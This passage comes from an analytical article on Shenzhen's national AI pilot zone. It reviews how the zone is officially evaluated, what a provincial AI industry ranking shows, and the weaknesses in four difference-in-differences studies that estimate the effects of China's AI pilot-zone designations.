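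The fourth list includes a riskier proposal from a district court in Longhua, which wanted to use AI to automate more than 200 steps in enforcing judgments and to profile debtors in search of hidden assets. The court aimed to handle cases at least 30% more efficiently, but this target doesn't account for the harm to debtors whom the system wrongly suspects of hiding money.

Xinhua quoted a resident of Longgang district who now pays the water bill by speaking to the city's iShenzhen app, which replaced a trip to a service hall. The agency also reported that 30 leading hospitals had deployed large AI models, which had assisted in diagnosing more than 100,000 complex cases in early tumour screening. It gave no figures for missed tumours or false alarms. The article, a favourable feature, is decent evidence of what the city has deployed but much weaker evidence that residents are better off.

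By February 2025, Futian district was using AI "digital employees", each with a human guardian who supervised it and was responsible if something went wrong. Some government workers worried about their careers, including a new recruit who had just passed the civil service exam. Others in the field expected AI to take over routine paperwork and leave people more time for analysis and emergencies. Futian's records of hiring, duties and working hours from before and after the digital employees arrived could help show which group was right.

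## Official evaluations and statistical studies of the zone

Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2019 Guidelines, Shenzhen's city government had to write a summary of the pilot zone's work before the end of each year. Guangdong's science and technology department would review the summary before it went to the ministry. The ministry would evaluate the zone "in due course", with no set date.

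The 2019 Guidelines contain no criteria for this evaluation and no procedure for removing a zone that does badly. They don't require anyone to publish the city's reports or the Ministry of Science and Technology's evaluation, although they call for prompt publicity about new results and breakthroughs. Good news from a zone was therefore more likely to reach the public than bad news. Only Shenzhen's first report, due about ten weeks after the approval letter, clearly fell under these terms, because the ministry replaced them with the revised Guidelines before the second report was due.

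The number of zones is the easiest of the programme's goals to check. CSET counted 11 by March 2020, and *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence* lists 18 (17 cities and one county, Deqing), close to the target of about 20. But the count includes every zone the ministry approved, regardless of what the zone did afterwards. The ministry also wanted "a number of" effective policy tools, practices for other places to copy, and leading AI hubs by 2023, but gave no figures for these.

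### Guangdong's place in an industry ranking

Liu, Li and colleagues, in *China's New Generation AI Technology Industry Region Competitiveness Evalution Index*, ranked the AI industries of 31 provincial-level regions. Liu directs an economics institute at Nankai University in Tianjin. The 2022 edition uses data up to December 2021 and combines 24 indicators into six parts with these weights:

- companies' size and capacity for innovation, 43.7%
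- universities and research institutes, 21.3%
- investment, 18.7%
- international openness, 7.8%
- conferences and industry alliances, 5.1%
- government response, 3.5%

Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, came second with a score of 69.5, behind Beijing at 83.0 and ahead of Shanghai at 33.1. Guangdong ranked first for its companies, and Shenzhen's companies had the highest average valuation.

Guangdong has ranked second in every edition since 2018, the year before the ministry approved Shenzhen's pilot zone. Its rank is therefore no evidence that the designation helped. It is also poor evidence that the designation did not help, because Guangdong could rise only one place and its score also includes Guangzhou, which has its own pilot zone.

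The scores are also relative. For each indicator, Liu and colleagues gave the weakest region 0 and the strongest 100, and placed the others in between. If every region doubled its number of AI companies, the scores for that indicator would not change. The "government response" part counts AI industrial parks and published policies, so a province gets credit for issuing a policy whether or not the policy works.

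The index helps identify where China's AI industry is strong, but to measure the effect of a designation, researchers also need an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences is a common way to make that estimate. Researchers take the change in places that received a policy and subtract the change over the same period in places that did not:

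$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{pilot, after}} - Y_{\text{pilot, before}}) - (Y_{\text{other, after}} - Y_{\text{other, before}})$$

Suppose a pilot city has 1,000 AI companies before its approval and 1,300 a few years later, while an ordinary city goes from 400 to 600. The pilot city gained 300 companies and the ordinary city 200, so the estimated effect of approval is 100 companies. This calculation uses the ordinary city's gain as an estimate of what the pilot city would have gained without approval. If the pilot city would have gained 300 anyway, perhaps because it had better universities, the true effect is zero.

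The estimated effect also depends on the units. In percentage terms, the pilot city grew by 30% and the ordinary city by 50%, so the same four numbers give an effect of *minus* 20 percentage points. This problem is worst when the pilot cities start out much bigger than the rest, as they do in AI.

With many cities and years, researchers usually fit an equation like this one:

$$Y_{it} = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

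Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome in city $i$ in year $t$. The term $\mu_i$ accounts for permanent features of the city, such as being on the coast, and $\lambda_t$ accounts for anything that affected all cities equally that year. $X_{it}$ stands for other measured factors, such as income, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for whatever remains. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the city has the title and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the title.

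This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so researchers test whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy. Passing the test makes the assumption more believable, but it does not rule out some other event that affected the pilot cities at the same time as the policy.

### Four estimates from two programmes

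Several recent studies apply this method to Chinese AI zones. Yang (2026), in *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, studied share prices, and Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?*, studied grain. Both used the science ministry's pilot zones only as a secondary test in papers about AI more generally.

Wang (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship*, studied whether adults aged 18 to 44 run their own businesses. Han, Sun and Zhong (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, studied innovation in cities. Both studies used the industry ministry's application pilot zones. Wang calls them "AI pilot zones", but the cities and dates in the paper match the ministry's list.

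| Study | Designation | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Pilot zone | 30,861 company-years, 2015–2024 | −0.073 and −0.051 on two measures of crash risk |
| Bai and colleagues | Pilot zone | 4,421 city-years in 296 cities, 2010–2024 | +0.1009 in grain output per person |
| Wang | Application pilot zone | 3,794 survey observations, 2014–2022 | +48.4 percentage points in the chance of running a business |
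| Han and colleagues | Application pilot zone | 3,396 city-years in 283 cities, 2012–2023 | +2.189 standard deviations on an innovation index |

Share-price crash risk is a share's tendency to suffer rare, steep falls. Yang's two estimates are each about a tenth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Companies in pilot cities and elsewhere showed no clear difference in trend from five to two years before approval. On one measure, the gap then widened from −0.030 in the year of approval to −0.221 five years later. Because the sample ends in 2024, the five-year figure can come only from zones that Yang dates to 2019, which should include Shenzhen along with Beijing and Shanghai.

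Yang writes that the ministry set up all 18 zones in 2019 and 2020, but Zhengzhou, Shenyang and Harbin joined in November 2021. If Yang's calculation uses the dates in the text, it treats companies in those three cities as having the policy before they did, though Shenzhen's date would still be right.

A more worrying error is in the summary statistics, where Yang gives companies' debt ratios a range of 0.001 to 0.999 and a standard deviation of 3.932. A standard deviation can't exceed the range of the data, so either the table or the data behind it contains a mistake.

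The estimate by Bai and colleagues equals about 22% of the average grain output per person in their sample, which is large for a programme centred on cities with strong AI industries. The estimate is similar, at 0.0947, if the effect starts a year after approval. Bai and colleagues call the programme an "exogenous policy shock", meaning one unrelated to the cities' own paths, although the ministry picked cities for their strength in AI. They report no parallel-trend test for this comparison.

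Another of their checks casts doubt on the published results. They re-ran their main model, which relates grain output to an index of AI development, without the years affected by major shocks. This removed 296 observations, yet every coefficient and test statistic in the table stayed the same, which almost never happens with real data.

The study's 17 pilot-zone cities include Shenzhen, but the average effect makes no sense there. If the unit is tonnes per person, as the sample average of 0.462 suggests, a city of more than 17 million people would need to harvest about 1.7 million extra tonnes of grain a year, and Shenzhen has hardly any farmland. A grain-rich pilot city such as Harbin might account for much of the average effect.

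**Young entrepreneurs.** Only 12.8% of the observations in Wang's sample are of people running a business, so a rise of 48.4 percentage points would be very large. Wang attributes it to a "big push", in which the zones lowered several barriers at once and led many young people to start businesses. The estimate without control variables is 13.7 points.

Wang's summary statistics suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the study's main result seems to depend on two survey responses, possibly from the same person in different years. The variable for living in a pilot city after its designation has a standard deviation of 0.023. For a yes-or-no variable with 3,794 observations, this means that the value was "yes" in only two of them (three would give 0.028).

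Wang ran many checks, including a parallel-trend test, 500 random reassignments of the policy to other cities, and a comparison limited to provinces that contain a pilot city, which gave an estimate of 46.5 points. None of these checks can make up for having almost no one in the treated group. The reported standard errors are small, but the usual formulas are unreliable with so few treated cases. Wang also describes the sample as a balanced panel, with everyone present in all five survey waves, but the number of observations in such a panel would be divisible by five, and 3,794 is not.

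**Innovation.** Of the four studies, Han and colleagues tested their method most thoroughly. They found no clear difference in trends between pilot and other cities before the policy, and a growing gap from one year after it. They also tried newer versions of difference-in-differences designed for policies that reach cities in batches, because the older method sometimes uses early pilot cities as the comparison for later ones, which can distort the result.

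Han and colleagues conclude that the newer methods support their finding. The estimated effect stays positive but is much smaller. One method gives 0.75, apparently on the same scale as the original 2.189, and another gives 82 index points, or about half a standard deviation. The batch problem probably doesn't explain the drop, because comparisons with cities that never joined made up 99.6% of the weight in the original estimate.

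The original estimate may be large partly because Han and colleagues measured innovation in index points, and the index ranges from almost zero to nearly 4,000. With 20% growth, a city at 1,000 gains 200 points and a city at 10 gains 2. Steady growth in a few big cities can therefore look like a policy effect. Such growth should also have opened a gap between pilot cities and other cities before the policy, but the test for that gap is not very sensitive because there are only nine pilot cities.

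### Shenzhen's own figures

Han and colleagues also give yearly growth rates for each pilot city's innovation index, which allow a rough check on Shenzhen alone. They count Shenzhen as a pilot city from 2020. Its index grew by an average of 20.0% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 18.8% a year from 2020 to 2023.

Shenzhen's record has no visible jump to match an effect of two standard deviations. But the slight slowdown doesn't prove that the designation failed, because the pandemic began in 2020 and growth might have been even slower without the title.

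Han and colleagues cite the rise in Shenzhen's growth from 18.3% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2021 as a sign that the policy encouraged innovation. But growth rose in 2021 in all nine pilot cities they followed, including five that had only just received the title, and fell in all nine in both 2022 and 2023. A common cause, such as the pandemic or a change in patenting, seems a more likely explanation than Shenzhen's designation.

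None of the four studies gives a separate estimate for Shenzhen. An accurate average over many cities could still be far off for one of them, especially one as unusual as Shenzhen.

### Cities that were already ahead

Wang acknowledges that officials did not choose the pilot cities at random, as do Han and colleagues. Wang argues that this does not bias the result as long as the chosen cities and the others would have followed parallel trends without designation. That is statistically correct, and it is why the tests of earlier trends matter. Wang concedes that another change that coincided with designation could still bias the result.

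Han and colleagues also use matching, which compares each pilot city with cities that seemed similarly likely to be chosen but were not. Matching is sensible for a mid-sized pilot city but works less well for Shenzhen, because the cities most like it, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, are also pilot cities. The best remaining match could be a city with a much smaller AI industry.

### Separating the two designations

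Researchers sometimes confuse the two programmes. *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* (Xie, Luo and Tan, 2025) used the application pilot zones to study companies' environmental, social and governance scores, and concluded that AI improves them. The paper lists the places and dates of the industry ministry's programme, but describes the zones' priorities as technology demonstration, policy experiments and social experiments, which are the science ministry's priorities for its own zones. Readers could easily mistake the result for evidence about the science ministry's programme, which the study did not test.

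Ten of the 12 cities with application pilot zones, all except Qingdao and Nanjing, also have a pilot zone from the science ministry. A study of either designation therefore captures much of the other's effect unless the researchers control for the other designation.

Yearly data cannot separate the pilot zone's effect on Shenzhen from the effects of two other 2019 policies. The city received the pilot zone title and a second title in October 2019, two months after the package that made it a "demonstration zone". Han and colleagues follow a common rule that a policy starting in the second half of a year counts from the next year. Under this rule, the variables for all three policies would be 0 up to 2019 and 1 from 2020, so a regression could not estimate their effects separately.

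The usual city and year effects do not remove the influence of the August package, which was new and specific to Shenzhen. City effects remove only Shenzhen's permanent characteristics, and year effects remove only changes common to all cities. Even a perfect parallel-trend test for the years up to 2018 would not show how much of the later change came from the package.

Researchers could learn more about the science ministry's programme by comparing cities that have its title but not the industry ministry's, such as Hefei, Chongqing, Xi'an and Suzhou, with similar cities that have neither. This would give an average effect for those cities. Applying it to Shenzhen would still take some guesswork, because Shenzhen also became a national "demonstration zone" two months before its pilot zone was approved.
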